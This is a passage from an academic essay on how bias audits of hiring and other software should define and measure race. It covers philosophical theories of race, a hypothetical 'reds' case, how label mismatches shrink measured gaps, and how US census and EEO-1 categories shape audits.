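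Spencer's rule of membership could also make an audit less accurate. On his theory, anyone with any genetic variant from the African population is Black to some degree. If many applicants had a little African ancestry that no employer knew about, counting them as Black would understate the discrimination against applicants whom employers see as Black.

Spencer first defended his biological account of race in 2014 but now gives it a smaller role. In *A More Radical Solution to the Race Problem* (2019), he argues that every theory of race in the United States has been wrong, including his own, because Americans use the word in several senses. An auditor who accepts this still has to decide which sense suits the audit.

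### Races as social kinds

Many philosophers hold that races are real but social. Haslanger (2019), in *Tracing the Sociopolitical Reality of Race*, bases her account on racialized groups, a term that generally means groups whom others treat as if they were races, whether or not races exist. Her own definition is stricter. A group is racialized in a given society if its members meet three conditions:

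1. People observe or imagine them to have bodily features that the society takes as evidence of ancestry in a certain region.
2. In the light of the society's prevailing ideology, these features mark them as suited to certain social positions, which are in fact subordinate or privileged.
3. Meeting the first two conditions plays a part in their systematic subordination or privilege.

Haslanger holds that races in the United States are racialized groups in this sense. She does not offer the definition for every country. For Brazil, she would add education and class to the second condition.

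Haslanger's main argument is that people can be wrong about the nature of a thing that exists. Hippocrates thought an excess of black bile caused cancer, and doctors who rejected his theory still accepted that his patients were ill. People once believed that monarchs received their power from God. When they gave up this belief, they still had monarchs and could explain their power in social terms. She thinks Americans can likewise stop believing in racial natures and still recognise the groups that the belief helped to create.

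Haslanger also argues that anyone who calls race an illusion must find another explanation for racial inequality. She thinks false beliefs about race, the obvious candidate, are only a small part of what keeps the inequality going. Gaps in education also depend on who owns wealth, where people live, how much university costs, and the use of local property taxes to fund schools. These factors would still have effects if everyone stopped believing in racial natures.

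Brewer also thinks races are social kinds, but wants to explain why they seem so stable. He calls race a "regulatory kind", meaning a social kind that institutions keep in place through a feedback loop. An institution uses a social classification, such as a census list, to process data. The results come out in the same categories, and the institution takes them as a reason to keep using the list. The loop can make a category look natural even when no natural property unites its members.

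On either account, an audit by race compares groups that occupy different positions in a society. Their outcomes are not unequal by definition, since C in the hiring example could be a subordinate group in Haslanger's sense and still have an impact ratio of 1.00. Haslanger notes that a statement about unequal outcomes between races describes a correlation between social position and outcome, and that a claim about the cause needs further evidence. B's ratio of 0.75 would show that its members did worse in this selection, but not why.

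The most persistent objection to social accounts is that they count too many groups as races. In *Janus-Faced Race*, Hochman tests the philosopher Phila Msimang's definition of races as stereotyped groups whose membership people regard as fixed and inherited. His example is Scottish coalminers, whom a 1606 law bound to their employers for life. Their children were generally regarded as serfs too, and other people held demeaning views of the miners, so they would qualify as a race under this definition. Haslanger's definition seems to avoid this result because it requires bodily features that people take as signs of regional ancestry. But Hochman thinks any attempt to define race purely by social relations will have the same problem.

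### Racialized groups without races

Hochman thinks there are no races, only racialized groups, which he defines as groups that people mistake for biological races. He compares them to the women hanged as witches. Their accusers gave them the status of witches, with terrible consequences, but this did not make them witches. Hochman uses the comparison against the philosopher Ásta, who holds that race is a status other people confer on a person. He thinks that by the same reasoning she would have to say the women really were witches.

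Kaplan once believed that races were real and socially constructed, but now agrees with Hochman that they are not. He contrasts witches with cocktail parties. Something is a cocktail party partly because people regard it as one, so cocktail parties are genuine social constructions. A witch was supposed to have made a pact with the devil, and people's belief that someone had done so could not make it true. Kaplan thinks races are like witches because the groups that people call races lack the features that were supposed to make them races.

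Racial inequality is still real on this view, because the way people are treated can have biological effects even when the belief behind the treatment is false. Kaplan cites the gap of about five years in life expectancy between Black and white Americans, and attributes the major health disparities to how people have treated those they assigned to different races.

A common objection is that many people value their racial identity and do not think it rests on a mistake. Hochman answers that Black pride is pride in a racialized group with a real history. Kaplan is less sure about identity. He suggests that people who reclaim a category can create a new social group based on shared experience rather than the false beliefs that first brought them together.

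Much of the disagreement with Haslanger is about the word "race". *Race and the Problem of Empty Concept Dependency* argues that the two sides largely agree about how the groups came to exist. They exist because people used an empty concept, one that nothing in the world fits. The paper therefore denies that races exist, while Haslanger would say that people misunderstood the concept but that it was never empty.

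Hochman thinks the choice of word matters because most people still hear "race" as a biological term. He cites a survey in which people who believed in race, whether as biological or social, were more likely to have racist attitudes than people who did not. This correlation does not show that persuading people to drop the word would change their attitudes.

The practical difference for an auditor is small. The table's heading would change from "race" to "racialized group", but group B would still contain the same 300 applicants and have an impact ratio of 0.75. The ratio would measure what happened to people whom others see as belonging to a race.

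### Race as an illusion to replace

In *A Theory of Race*, Glasgow also holds that race, as people ordinarily understand it, is an illusion. As Haslanger summarises his argument, the ordinary concept requires each race to have a distinctive set of visible biological traits. Human appearance does not divide that way, so nothing fits the concept.

Some philosophers infer that people should stop talking about race. Glasgow rejects this inference because people may still need racial language to make sense of social life. His proposal, racial reconstructionism, is to keep words such as "race", "Black" and "white" but use them to refer to wholly social categories. Hochman proposes something similar but would replace the word "race" as well as the idea.

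Haslanger replies that Glasgow gives up on the ordinary concept too easily. Every proposed condition for being a person has counterexamples, but nobody concludes that there are no persons. A concept that serves many purposes can survive the loss of one condition. Keeping the old words also creates a practical problem, because if Hochman is right about how the public understands them, readers of an audit would take "race" to mean something biological whatever the auditor intended.

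In *Glasgow’s Reply to Haslanger, Jeffers, and Spencer*, Glasgow has since concluded that race is either not real or real only in a very basic way that neither biological nor social facts capture. He also argues that Spencer's populations do not match what people ordinarily mean by race.

On Glasgow's account, race in the ordinary sense is a biological division that does not exist. Applicants' answers to a question about race on a form are still informative, because people learn which box to tick from the way their society classifies them. An audit based on those answers would measure a gap between social groups under a misleading name, which his proposal would correct.

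### The "reds"

None of these positions supports premise 3. A defender of the premise would be wrong to reject them all as elaborate ways for philosophers to take a superstition seriously, as a hypothetical case shows.

On an imaginary island, people believe that some families have "red blood" that makes them lazy. These families' blood and habits are ordinary. Everyone knows the families by surname, and employers avoid hiring their members, who are called reds. In one year, 1,000 islanders apply for jobs, including 200 reds. Employers hire 40 of the reds, or 20%, and 480 of the other 800, or 60%. The impact ratio for reds is 20% divided by 60%, or 0.33.

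"Red" is a folk category, and the belief in "red blood" behind it has no basis in biology. But the reds who were denied jobs because of that belief have no wages, and they would still have none if everyone on the island stopped believing in red blood that evening. Their loss is distinct from the belief that caused it, so an auditor can measure it without sharing the employers' views about blood, just as a historian can count the women hanged as witches without believing in witchcraft.

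The auditor has to use the employers' category. Suppose an auditor comes from a country where the important division is between northerners and southerners, and sorts the applicants that way. If each group has 500 people, including 100 reds, employers will have hired 260 from each. Both selection rates are 52% and the impact ratio is 1.00, so the auditor reports that hiring on the island is fair.

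The imported categories could also overlap with the local one. Suppose 150 of the reds are northerners and 50 are southerners:

| Group | Reds hired | Others hired | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northerners | 30 of 150 | 210 of 350 | 48% | 0.86 |
| Southerners | 10 of 50 | 270 of 450 | 56% | 1.00 |

The auditor now finds a gap, but it is small enough to pass the four-fifths rule. The gap also suggests that employers are biased against northerners, when they actually treat northerners and southerners from the same kind of family alike.

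The reds may not be a race under any of the philosophers' definitions. They do not meet Haslanger's condition about bodily features, because employers identify them by surname. An audit of their treatment would still be worth doing, so an auditor does not have to decide what a race is before measuring how employers treat a group.

### Software with no racial concept

The island's employers have the category in mind when they make decisions, but a hiring program may receive no surnames and contain nothing that corresponds to the idea of a red. If reds do badly anyway, a defender of premise 3 can say that the auditor brought in the category from outside and could just as well have sorted the applicants by birth month.

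Almost any division of a population will show some gap. Suppose a program gives each of 1,000 applicants the same 55.5% chance of selection, which was the overall rate in the example with groups A, B and C. An auditor who sorts them by birth month will have about 83 people in each group. The standard error of a month's selection rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.555 \times 0.445}{83}} \approx 0.055$$

or about 5.5 percentage points. Among twelve such rates, the highest and lowest will typically be about 1.6 standard errors above and below the average, at roughly 64.4% and 46.6%. The unluckiest month would then have an impact ratio of about 0.72. This is worse than B's 0.75, although the program picked people by lottery.

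Statistical tests can deal with this kind of gap. The difference between the two extreme months is about 2.3 standard errors, which is not significant once the auditor accounts for having picked them from twelve. The gap between A and B is about four standard errors. If the auditor repeated the test on new applicants, a different month would probably come last, while a real disadvantage for B would show up again.

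However, some gaps by birth month could be real. Suppose people born in summer do slightly worse at school because they are the youngest in their class, and this slightly weakens their applications. With a million applicants, a gap of one percentage point between two months would be about four standard errors, as clear statistically as the gap between A and B. An auditor can use a significance test to rule out chance as an explanation, but needs some other basis for deciding which of the remaining gaps matter.

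#### Shared treatment

One reason to care more about race than birth month is that people treat members of a racial group in similar ways because of their race. People born in the same month are not usually treated alike because of it. This reason is not specific to race, since it would also apply to birth month in a town where employers refused to hire people born in November.

Shared treatment can affect a program's decisions even if the program has no category for the group. Suppose the island's employers buy software that learns from their past hiring decisions. Most reds live near the harbour, and the software learns to reject applicants with harbour addresses. Reds continue to lose jobs because of what employers used to believe, although nobody needs to think about blood any more. An auditor would find this by comparing the software's decisions about reds with its decisions about everyone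 else.

Shared treatment is a good reason to look for a gap by race, but a gap alone does not prove that such treatment caused it, so each case needs its own evidence. For example, if the software had learned from accurate records of job performance, a gap would not show that it was copying the employers' prejudice.

#### Accumulated disadvantage

A gap can also matter because it adds to disadvantages the same people already have, such as those in Haslanger's examples of housing, wealth and school funding. These disadvantages help explain how a program that learns from accurate records could still select fewer people from B, since applicants who went to worse schools and had less chance to gain experience may be less prepared for the job.

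Small disadvantages can add up to a large one. Suppose members of B are 90% as likely as members of A to get through each of four stages: finishing school, getting a degree, finding a first job and winning a promotion. Each stage would pass the four-fifths rule if an auditor tested it separately, but members of B would be only $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$ times as likely as members of A to get through all four. A gap by birth month matters less if it occurs at one stage and fades, or if different months do badly at different stages.

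An employer could object that the schools are at fault, not the program. This may be right, and the same dispute arose over the program that satisfied equal opportunity but failed demographic parity. The objection is about who is responsible for the gap. It does not show that the gap is unreal, and an employer who makes it already assumes that members of B had worse schooling.

Accumulated disadvantage is not unique to race either. Hochman observes that economic, political and legal inequalities also exist between classes, genders and age groups. An auditor who examines racial gaps because of accumulated disadvantage should be willing to examine gaps by class too, even if the law does not require it.

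#### Legal protection

The law protects people from discrimination by race but not by birth month, so an auditor in New York has to report the racial gap and not the gap between birth months. That legal difference does not explain why the racial gap matters. The reds would have a grievance even if the island had no law against discrimination. And a gap of one percentage point between June and July would not become an injustice if a legislature made birth month a protected category.

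A legal list can still improve an audit. An auditor who can choose any division after seeing the data can search until one makes the program look bad, or keep only those that make it look fair. A list that the law fixes in advance prevents this and lets outsiders compare one audit with another. These advantages depend on the list containing the right categories. The auditor who sorted the islanders into northerners and southerners would have missed the reds even if that list had been fixed years before.

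### What remains of premise 3

Premise 3 is false as a general claim. The category of reds belongs entirely to a folk scheme, but an auditor who uses it still measures lost jobs. The premise does hold for some folk categories, such as star signs in places where nobody acts on them and no sign is associated with disadvantage.

The inheritance argument therefore needs a narrower premise. Under that premise, a category belongs in an audit for unfairness only if, in the population under study, membership is connected with how people are treated or with disadvantages that have built up over time. "Red" meets this condition on the island but not in a country where nobody has heard of red blood. Haslanger's evidence gives strong reason to think that broad racial categories meet it in the United States, but an auditor cannot assume that every category on an American form does, or that the same list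 would work abroad.

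## The different things a race label can record

Americans do not always agree about a person's race, unlike the people on the imaginary island, who all agreed about who was a red. A person's own answer can differ from an employer's guess, so an auditor with good reason to compare outcomes by race still has to decide whose answer to use.

### Roth's dimensions of race

The sociologist Wendy Roth (2016), in *The multiple dimensions of race*, argues that people use the word "race" for several variables that are correlated but distinct, and that findings of inequality can depend on which one a researcher picks. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, brought her scheme into research on AI systems. Their version of her table pairs each dimension with the usual way of measuring it and with outcomes it may suit:

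| Dimension | Meaning | Usual measurement | Outcomes it may suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | How people see their own race, with no fixed list | Open question | Voting, political mobilisation, social networks, choice of where to live |
| Self-classification | The box a person ticks on a fixed list | Closed question | Population change, births and deaths, rates of disease |
| Observed race, from appearance | The race others take a person to be at first sight | Interviewer's first impression | Racial profiling, discrimination in public places |
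| Observed race, from interaction | The race others take a person to be after noticing language, accent or surname | Interviewer's judgement after a conversation | Discrimination in work and housing |
| Reflected race | The race a person believes others see | "What race do most people think you are?" | Discrimination as the person perceives it |
| Phenotype | Physical appearance | Ratings or measurements of skin colour, hair, eyes, nose and lips | Much the same as observed race, but by degree instead of by category |

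Roth's own list also includes racial ancestry. Hanna and colleagues leave it out because many specialists object to using "race" for genetic ancestry.

The pairings make sense given how each outcome arises. A police officer choosing which driver to stop relies mostly on appearance, while a landlord on the telephone hears an accent and a surname. A disease rate is the number of cases divided by the population. The US census has asked people to classify themselves since 1960, so researchers who take the population from the census need to label the cases the same way.

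One person can have a different race on each dimension. Suppose a woman moves from Salvador to New York. She thinks of herself as *morena*, but the form at her new job has no such box, so she ticks "two or more races". Strangers take her for white until she speaks, and then they take her for Hispanic. Researchers could correctly record any of these four labels, depending on which dimension they measured.

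Anatole Broyard, a book critic for the *New York Times*, came from a Louisiana Creole family and cut ties with them to pass as white. *Racial Fluidity and Inequality in the United States* (Saperstein and Penner 2012) points out that a study that classified him by how others saw him would count his income and his children's successes among those of white people.

Official records often do not show which dimension of race they contain. Pamela Oliver, a sociologist who studies imprisonment in Wisconsin, told Hanna and colleagues that a person's race can change from one record to another within a single jurisdiction. They also asked Jeff Larson, one of the journalists who analysed COMPAS, how Broward County had classified its defendants by race, and he said he did not know. Police can record race from a person's own answer, other state records or an officer's impression. The COMPAS analysis,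 the best-known finding of racial bias in an algorithm, may therefore be based on self-classification, observed race or a mixture.

### Evidence that the choice changes results

Howell and Emerson (2017), in *So What "Should" We Use?*, compared five measures of race to see which accounted for the most variation in income, education and self-rated health. Contexts' *Measuring Race to Measure Inequality*, a short summary of their study, lists the five:

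- the census list of seven categories, which does not treat Hispanic as a race
- the same list with Hispanic added
- a "pentagon" of white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American
- a three-way division into whites, "honorary whites" and a "collective Black" group
- a rating of skin colour that ignores descent

The pentagon accounted for the most variation and skin colour for the least. Contexts takes this to suggest that these inequalities follow group membership rather than appearance. That may be right, but skin colour ratings would also account for little variation if the raters were inconsistent. Four of the five measures are just different lists of categories, so the study is better evidence about which list to use than about which of Roth's dimensions to use. The measure that best accounts for income differences across a whole country may not be the best for detecting what a particular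 landlord or hiring program does.

A newer study, *A Roadmap for Inequality Research* (Williams-Baron and Saperstein, 2026), compares the dimensions more directly. It uses the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which has followed 12,686 Americans since 1979, when they were between 14 and 22 years old. The survey contains four measures of race: a "screener" label from 1978, the respondents' own answers in 1979 and in 2002, and labels that interviewers assigned in 17 rounds of the survey. Williams-Baron and Saperstein coded these measures in 29 ways and tested how well each version accounted for wages, salary, unemployment, depression and school discipline, separately for women and men.

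The survey's guide recommends the screener, but it was not the best version for any outcome. No other version was best for every outcome. The screener combines interviewers' impressions with the father's race, the language spoken at home and whether the family's surname was on a list of Spanish surnames. Interviewers were instructed to record people of Filipino descent as Hispanic. A label made this way does not correspond to any one of Roth's dimensions.

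The choice of race measure affected the size of the inequalities. The estimated unemployment rate for men who called themselves Black in 2002 was about 26% higher than the rate for men recorded as Black in the screener or in the 1979 answers. Part of the difference may come from timing, since the study measured unemployment between 2002 and 2006, and from changes in the wording of the question.

Williams-Baron and Saperstein then combined respondents' own answers with interviewers' labels. In eight of ten comparisons, the combination did clearly better than any single measure, even after a statistical penalty for its extra variables. A model using self-identification alone predicted a 29.2% chance that a woman who called herself Black had ever been suspended or expelled from school. When the model also included interviewers' labels, that figure fell to 21.9%, with a separate estimate of 25.4%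 for women whom interviewers always saw as Black. This fits the idea that teachers reacted partly to how a girl looked. The interviewers were not her teachers, though, and most of their labels date from after she had left school. Williams-Baron and Saperstein also leave open whether the measures capture different things or are imperfect readings of the same thing.

Sometimes the choice makes little difference. Earlier research had found that referees in the men's professional basketball league in the United States called more fouls on players of a different race from their own, a finding that made the front page of the *New York Times* in 2007. In *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection*, Colombe, Krumer and colleagues (2025) studied fouls in the WNBA, the main US women's professional basketball league, to learn how that publicity affected its referees. They used human raters and a computer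 program to classify players and referees as Black or not, and also measured skin tone on a continuous scale.

Colombe and colleagues found no racial bias from 2004 to 2006. From 2007 to 2010, players received fewer fouls when more of the referees were of the opposite race, which they interpret as overcorrection. Players also received fewer fouls the more their skin tone differed from the referees'. The effect was gone by 2011 to 2014. Race and skin tone thus supported the same conclusion, but the researchers took both from photographs, so this agreement does not show that players' self-reported race would have given the same result.

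Auditors of medical software are likely to meet this problem in health records. *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that race data in US administrative databases are more often wrong for patients who are not white, and that the quality of the data depends partly on whether the patient or an observer supplied them. *Beyond the Boxes, Part 3*, an IAPHS guide for population health researchers, warns that people who use electronic health records may be analysing observed race without knowing it.

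A race label that differs from the patient's own answer is wrong only if that answer is the standard. It usually is when counting cases of a disease. But suppose a receptionist guesses a patient's race, and a doctor makes the same guess and takes the patient's pain less seriously because of it. The receptionist's entry would then be the better label for an audit of how the clinic treats pain, even if the patient would have ticked another box.

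### The dispute over racial fluidity

A person could have different races on different dimensions even if each stayed fixed. Saperstein and Penner argue that a person's race on a single dimension can also change, partly in response to success or failure in life.

In the same youth survey, the interviewer marked the respondent as black, white or other at the end of each interview. From one round to the next, 6% of these labels changed, and 20% of respondents had at least one change. Interviewers changed a respondent's recorded gender only 0.27% of the time, so careless marking is unlikely to explain most of the changes in race. Over 17 rounds, one respondent was marked white eight times, "other" five times and black four times.

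The labels varied with social position. Among people who had the same label in the previous round, those who had ever been poor had about 30% lower odds of being labelled "white". Saperstein and Penner estimated that a hypothetical married father living in an inner city, whom the previous interviewer had marked as white, had a 96% chance of being marked as white again. The chance was 85% if he was unmarried and had been in prison, unemployed for a long time and poor. Respondents' own answers in 1979 and 2002 followed a similar pattern. Saperstein and Penner conclude that inequality helps to determine who belongs to which race, and that white people look more successful partly because success makes people more likely to be classified as white.

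Of the 9,588 label changes Saperstein and Penner counted, 8,077 were between white and "other" and only 1,107 were between black and white. Interviewers had no Hispanic category, and critics pointed out that the labels of most Hispanic respondents changed at some point.

Kramer, DeFina and Hannon argued in a 2016 comment that measurement error could have produced the link with social position. They took data in which nobody's racial identity changed, altered 1.6% of the 1979 answers at random, and found effects about as large as those Saperstein and Penner had reported.

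Random errors in race labels can create a pattern. In *Racial Fluidity, Social Status, and Measurement Error*, Gullickson shows this with a simulation of 9,000 people in an advantaged group, 10% of them unemployed, and 1,000 in a disadvantaged group, 20% of them unemployed. He changed 1% of the labels at random in each of two rounds. People labelled disadvantaged in both rounds had an unemployment rate of 20%. Those whose label changed from disadvantaged to advantaged had a rate of only 11%, because about nine in ten of them belonged to the advantaged group and had been mislabelled in the first round. A researcher who compared these two sets of people would think that having a job had helped some of them leave the disadvantaged group, even though nobody had changed groups.

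In *Still Searching for a True Race?*, Saperstein and Penner (2016) replied that their critics had put errors only into the earlier answers. When Saperstein and Penner put errors into both rounds of answers, the false effect of unemployment on identifying as black fell from 0.85 to 0.37 on the models' scale, about half the 0.76 in the real data. They also removed isolated labels, such as a single "other" in a run of "white", and found similar results.

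Their reply is less convincing for interviewers' labels. In the same test, random error produced an average effect of unemployment on being labelled black of 0.33, compared with 0.32 in the real data. For being labelled white, the effect was −0.26 with random error and −0.29 in the real data. This kind of model would therefore show nearly all of the effect even if every change of label were an accident.

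A better method compares each person only with themselves at other times. In Gullickson's simulation, random errors did not systematically bias such comparisons. Saperstein and Penner report that several of their results hold when they use this method. Hannon and DeFina (2016), in *Can Incarceration Really Strip People of Racial Privilege?*, applied it to an earlier study by Saperstein and Penner and found that interviewers were no more likely to label people black when interviewing them in prison or jail. Of 620 respondents who had been in prison or jail, 61 were labelled white less often in those interviews than before, and another 61 more often. Saperstein and Penner replied that same-person comparisons in other surveys support their findings, including one in which men who reported an arrest were more likely to be labelled black afterwards.

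The survey leaves little doubt that the same person's race label can change. The evidence that losing status causes these changes is weaker, especially the evidence that going to prison does.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as an error. Kramer, DeFina and Hannon blamed much of the inconsistency on "a flawed classification scheme". Gullickson objects that race, unlike years of education, has no true value that a label could get wrong. In his view, an error occurs only when a record fails to capture what someone meant at the time. An auditor needs to know whether labels vary at random or in response to the outcome under study, because the two kinds of variation affect a measured gap differently, but does not have to settle this disagreement.

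### How a mismatched label shrinks a gap

Suppose an employer treats people according to observed race, while the audit uses the boxes applicants ticked. In a version of the hiring example without group C, the true selection rates are 60% for people the employer sees as A and 45% for people it sees as B. The true gap is therefore 15 percentage points, and the true impact ratio is 0.75.

Let $p$ be the share of people labelled A whom the employer sees as A, and $q$ the share of people labelled B whom the employer sees as B. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the two true rates. If the label has no further effect once observed race is known, the rates that the auditor measures are averages of the true ones:

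$$m_A = p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B \qquad m_B = q\,r_B + (1-q)\,r_A$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives the measured gap:

$$m_A - m_B = (p + q - 1)(r_A - r_B)$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.8$, the multiplier is 0.7. Here are the results for 1,000 people with each label:

| Label | Selected among those seen as A | Selected among those seen as B | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 540 of 900 | 45 of 100 | 58.5% |
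| B | 120 of 200 | 360 of 800 | 48.0% |

The measured gap is 10.5 points and the impact ratio is 48.0 / 58.5, or 0.82. The audit passes the four-fifths rule when it should have failed, although the employer's behaviour is the same and every applicant ticked the box honestly. With $p$ at 0.9, the audit passes whenever $q$ is 0.88 or less.

If the label matches observed race perfectly, the multiplier is 1 and the auditor measures the whole gap. If $p + q = 1$, the label carries no information about observed race and the auditor measures no gap. As long as $p + q$ is above 1, this kind of mismatch can hide part of a gap but cannot create or reverse one, so a failed audit is stronger evidence of unequal treatment than a passed audit is of equal treatment.

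Mismatches between the race an employer perceives and the box an applicant ticks especially affect the results for small groups. Suppose the employer sees 10,000 applicants as A and 1,000 as B, and 2% of each group tick the other box. Then 20 people seen as B are labeled A, and 200 people seen as A are labeled B, where they make up 17% of everyone with that label. This makes $q$ 0.83 and reduces the measured gap by about a sixth, from 15 points to about 12.4.

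### When the formula fails

The derivation assumes that among people whom the employer sees as A, those who ticked B have the same chance of selection as the rest. This is false if the label is correlated with something else that affects the decision. Applicants who tick B may live in certain neighbourhoods or list a B students' society on their résumés, and a program may give them lower scores for it even if nobody would see them as B. Suppose the 200 people in the table who ticked B but look like A are selected at a rate of 50% instead of 60%. The measured rate for B then drops to 46% and the impact ratio to 0.79, so the audit now fails.

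Differences in appearance within a group can also make the assumption false. An employer who favours lighter skin may treat lighter-skinned people better even among those whom everyone sees as B. If the people in this group who tick A are mostly lighter-skinned, their selection rate will be higher than 45%, and the formula will give the wrong gap.

The most serious problem arises if the outcome changes the label. Suppose a company selects 60% of 1,000 members of group A and 60% of 1,000 members of group B. Afterwards, 5% of the rejected members of A (20 people) come to be labelled B, and 5% of the selected members of B (30 people) come to be labelled A. An auditor who used the new labels would find selection rates of 62.4% for A and 57.6% for B, a gap of almost five points, even though the company selected both groups at the same rate.

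If Saperstein and Penner are right, something like this happens in the United States, though usually more slowly than in the example. In hiring, an auditor can largely avoid the problem by using labels that applicants gave before the decision. It is harder to avoid in criminal justice, where an officer may record a person's race during the arrest being audited, or in a study that compares people's careers with the race they report in middle age.

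### Matching the label to the harm

The right label depends on how the harm arises. For software that scores video interviews, an auditor should find out what race applicants look and sound like to others, since the software may respond to a face or an accent. Self-classification suits an audit of a program that predicts how many people in each census group will need a vaccine.

Software that screens résumés is a harder case because it has no access to applicants' appearance. If it learned from past hiring decisions, as the island's software did, and the managers had met the applicants, the harm began with observed race. Hanna and colleagues pair workplace discrimination with observed race from interaction, but an employer may have only the race that applicants reported on a form. Self-reported race would be a better guide if the software penalised membership of organisations that people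 join because of how they identify.

An auditor who has only self-classification can still estimate the mismatch, for example by having people meet a sample of the applicants under conditions like those of the original interviews and record the race they take each applicant to be. If the sample gives $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.8$, and the formula's assumption holds, the auditor can divide the measured gap of 10.5 points by 0.7 to recover the 15 points. The division also magnifies chance error. A standard error of 2 points in the measured gap becomes about 2.9 points in the corrected gap, and more once the auditor allows for uncertainty about $p$ and $q$.

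The auditor should choose a label before seeing the results, as with the list of categories, because Williams-Baron and Saperstein could code race in 29 ways from a single survey.

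## Where audits get their categories and boundaries

Premise 2 of the inheritance argument is that bias audits take their categories from a folk taxonomy and hold them fixed. This is roughly true of audits that follow American employment law, because they take their list of categories from a federal form. Academic researchers who study AI bias mostly choose their own lists, which vary a great deal between papers.

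### The official list

Every US census since 1790 has recorded race in some form (Contreras, 2026, *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*), but the list of categories has changed with politics and immigration. Mickel (2024) gives several examples in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*. Before 1860, the categories were based on a distinction between Black and white. The census added Asian categories as immigrants arrived from Asia. In 1890, four of the eight categories were for people of African ancestry. "Hawaiian" and "part-Hawaiian" first appeared in 1960, the year after Hawaii became a state.

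The current scheme began in 1977, when OMB issued a directive on race and ethnicity for all federal data. Agencies had new duties to enforce civil rights laws and needed figures they could compare. OMB's 1997 revision let people choose more than one race. In a second revision, OMB (2024) merged the separate questions on race and Hispanic ethnicity into one, and gave people of Middle Eastern and North African descent their own category instead of counting them as white. There are now seven minimum categories, which OMB describes as "sociopolitical constructs".

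Officials write this list, so it is not strictly a folk taxonomy, but OMB adjusts it when ordinary usage moves away from it. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of the people who identified as Hispanic, more than 23 million, either gave no race or were counted under "Some Other Race". OMB took this as one of the main signs that the old list no longer fitted how people saw themselves. In a 2015 Census Bureau test on 1.2 million homes, Hispanic respondents used "Some Other Race" much less often when a single question combined race and ethnicity.

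The same test helped set the boundary of the new Middle Eastern category. Several commenters wanted it to include Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese. When the bureau offered the category, only 12.6% of Armenian respondents chose it, while 79.0% chose white. Among Sudanese respondents, 8.0% chose it and 87.2% chose Black. No Somali respondents chose it. OMB did not name the three groups in the category and called for more research on them.

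The wording of a question can also change which category people are counted in. The working group that advised OMB interviewed Afro-Latino people who had described themselves as both Black and Hispanic when they signed up, and about half of them ticked only "Hispanic" on the combined question. The much larger 2015 test found no significant drop in the Afro-Latino total, so the effect may be smaller than the interviews suggest. In the census, the share of Americans recorded with two or more races rose from 2.9% in 2010 to 10.2% in 2020. Contreras reports that the Census Bureau attributes a substantial part of the rise to better question design, coding and processing.

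The 2024 list may end up in only a few federal surveys. OMB (2025) postponed the final deadline for adopting it to September 2029, and OMB (2026) gave agencies until March 2027 to submit their plans. The Census Bureau then decided to use the 1997 standards in its large annual survey for 2027, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection on Race* (2026).

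In September 2026, the Census Bureau proposed in *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) to stop asking about race in the 2030 census and later ones, arguing that the count should be "colorblind". The campaign group Hands Off Our Census (2026) counted 149,928 public comments before the deadline of 2 November. The bureau must tell Congress by April 2027 which topics the census will cover. Contreras points out that even if the proposal succeeds, the government could still collect data on race through other surveys and administrative records.

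### How the list reaches an audit

American employers have filed the EEO-1 form since 1966. Greene (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* that companies with at least 100 employees must report the sex, race and ethnicity of their workers in ten broad job categories. New York City's law on hiring software, Local Law 144, takes its categories from this form. Federal officials, rather than the auditor in New York, therefore decided whether an applicant of Lebanese descent counts as white. The city's worked examples from 2023 have no Middle Eastern category.

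On 21 July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the form. The proposal drew nearly 3,000 comments, according to Law360's *EEOC Plan To End Data Surveys Draws About 3K Comments*. Grossi (2026) reports in *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* that neither this change nor the census change was final in mid-November.

Employers would still have a legal duty to keep such records, as Wiessner (2026) explains in *US anti-bias agency moves to end employer reporting of worker race*, so many companies could keep supplying auditors with data. But without the EEO-1, New York would have to keep using a list of categories that no federal agency maintains or write its own.

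### The lists researchers choose

Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, examined how researchers choose racial categories when no law specifies them. They selected all 60 full papers from the first three years of FAccT (2018 to 2020), a leading conference on fairness in computing, that dealt with race and used words such as "fair", "bias" or "disparate" in their abstracts. One of the three read each paper line by line and recorded which racial categories it used and why.

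Of the 60 papers, 24 discussed race without turning it into categories. Another 12 left the categories abstract, so that anyone who used the method could put in whatever groups they liked. The remaining 24 used specific categories:

| Type of scheme | Papers |
|---|---|
| Black and white, or close equivalents | 11 |
| White and non-white | 3 |
| Black and non-Black | 2 |
| More than two races | 8 |
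| Skin tone | 2 |

The column adds up to more than 24 because some papers used several schemes. Abdu and colleagues counted 14 distinct schemes, none of which exactly matched the census. The eight papers that used more than two racial categories had nine schemes in total. All nine included Black and white, seven included Hispanic, and five included Asian. Mickel writes that such lists tend to resemble the census categories, which is compatible with Abdu and colleagues finding no exact match.

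Category lists also varied within papers. One paper reported some results for seven categories, others for five, and others for Black and white people alone, without explaining why. The seven-category list had separate entries for Asian and Hispanic people, but the five-category list did not, and readers could not tell whether those people were counted as "Other" or excluded.

Only 3 of the 24 papers reported how they classified multiracial people. One put them in a "mixed" category, one counted them as "other", and one excluded them.

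Thirteen of the 60 papers gave some reason for their scheme. Many of the 60 had no specific scheme to defend, but even among the 24 that did, only 9 gave a reason. Many of the reasons were practical. One paper treated race and ethnicity as a single field because the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office stored them that way. Another reduced race to "White" and "not White" because some of the algorithms it compared could handle only two values. A third paper had no data on any sensitive attribute, so it used the first two-valued variable in its dataset as a substitute. A few reasons concerned the harm under study. One paper on face-analysis software chose skin type partly because default camera settings suit lighter skin.

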